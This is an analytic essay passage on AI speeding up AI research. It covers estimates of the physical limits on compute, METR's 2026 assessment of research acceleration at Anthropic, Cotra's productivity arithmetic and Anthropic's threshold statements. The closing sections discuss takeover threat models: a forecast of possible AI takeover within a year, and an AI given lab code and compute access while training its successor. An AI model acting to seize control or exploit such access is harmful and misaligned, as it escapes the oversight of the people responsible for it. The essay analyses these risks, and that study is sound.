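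Chollet is right that better AI comes from a whole system of people, machines and knowledge, but his argument weakens as AI takes over more of that system. If AI speeds up only one kind of work, the other kinds will limit progress, but they won't if AI also writes the code, designs the experiments and reads the results.

### How far away the physical limits are

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much "effective compute" could still grow. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for software quality, so software that does the same job with half the computation doubles effective compute.

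| Source of growth | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 10^13 times |
| Better chips | About 200 times with current technology, and about 10^6 in all |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | About 10^5 times |
| More chips, using all of the Sun's energy | About 10^9 times more again |

The first three rows multiply to about 10^24, if chips reach the higher figure.

The software estimate starts from the human brain, which does about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning. Davidson and colleagues assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with about 10^29, so if each calculation is equally useful, the brain learns about 100,000 times more efficiently. They then multiplied that by between 10^4 and 10^12, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably didn't find the best possible learning methods. The result is between 10^9 and 10^17,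 with 10^13 in the middle.

For chips, they used the minimum energy that physics requires to erase information. That minimum would allow about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, compared with about 10^13 when they wrote. Computing that avoids erasing information might allow even more per joule.

Davidson and colleagues call this a rough research note, and the software figure depends heavily on guesses, with the two ends of its range differing by a factor of 100 million. But even the low end would leave room for a billionfold improvement without any new chips. Physical limits will therefore stop growth eventually, but they give little reason to expect it to stop soon. Davidson and colleagues add that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

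Effective compute is also a measure of input. A billion times more of it would not let us forecast the weather a billion times further ahead, because errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. The distance to the physical limits shows how much thinking might become possible, but the limit on what that thinking can achieve depends on the task.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In 2026 there was direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Donations fund it, and it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them (Chan and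 Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The public part of their case relies on an index of test results that Anthropic keeps for its models, including unreleased ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

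When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the real acceleration would probably be smaller than it looks.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The size of the change surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

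Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

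A doubling of progress probably requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation has four steps:

1. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate.
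2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that with a fixed supply of computers, progress rises with the square root of the work.
3. Researchers then have to get between four and nine times as much done (2² to 3²).
4. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times.

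Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about twelve times. These reports are a weak check on the calculation, since people judge their own productivity poorly. Cotra also stresses that the calculation is uncertain. If it is roughly right, ten times as much work yields only twice the progress, so diminishing returns are already severe.

The process could still run away if AI's contribution keeps growing fast enough. If AI doubled the pace of research once and the pace then held steady, three years would bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace kept doubling, to four times the old rate in the second year and eight times in the third, the same three years would bring 14 years' worth. METR's estimate of a single rise in pace fits both patterns, so it doesn't establish that k is above 1. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration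 over the next year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated research. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when automating research is a plausible cause.

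In a public report in August, Anthropic described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version of the report, where it called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. On November 10, in a filing for its public share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

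A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The November statement is therefore a forecast and can't confirm METR's measurement, but it does show that a company with access to the redacted evidence expected its research to speed up that much.

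### From faster research to power in the world

METR treated progress and danger as separate questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

Faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't raise every ability equally, so it could make an AI much more dangerous in one field and hardly change it in another. In the large British experiment on political persuasion, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points to a model's effect on people's opinions. If that trend held and computation grew tenfold a year, doubling the pace would raise the yearly gain from 1.6 points to 3.2. But in computer security, a somewhat better model may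 find a flaw that gives access to thousands of machines at once.

Acceleration does reduce the time that everyone else has to respond. If a government needs two years to replace vulnerable software, and AI advances twice as fast as before, then by the end of those two years attackers will have AI that would previously have taken four years to develop. A lead also becomes more valuable, because a company six months ahead of its rivals would have an advantage that used to take a year to build, at least until they accelerated too.

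*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a forecast that goes much further. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months, and calls for a pause. METR's findings support his expectation of rapid progress. Whether a takeover is possible also depends on things METR's speed estimate doesn't measure, such as whether the systems would try to seize control, what they could access from inside the company, and whether people would notice in time.

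So far, most of the power that comes from faster research belongs to the company. Anthropic owns or rents the computers, decides what its models work on, and had the right to decide which of METR's evidence the public could read. That could change as AI takes over more of the research, because an AI that runs experiments needs access to the laboratory's code and computers, and may help train its own successor. The laboratory would already have given it much of what an intruder would have to steal.
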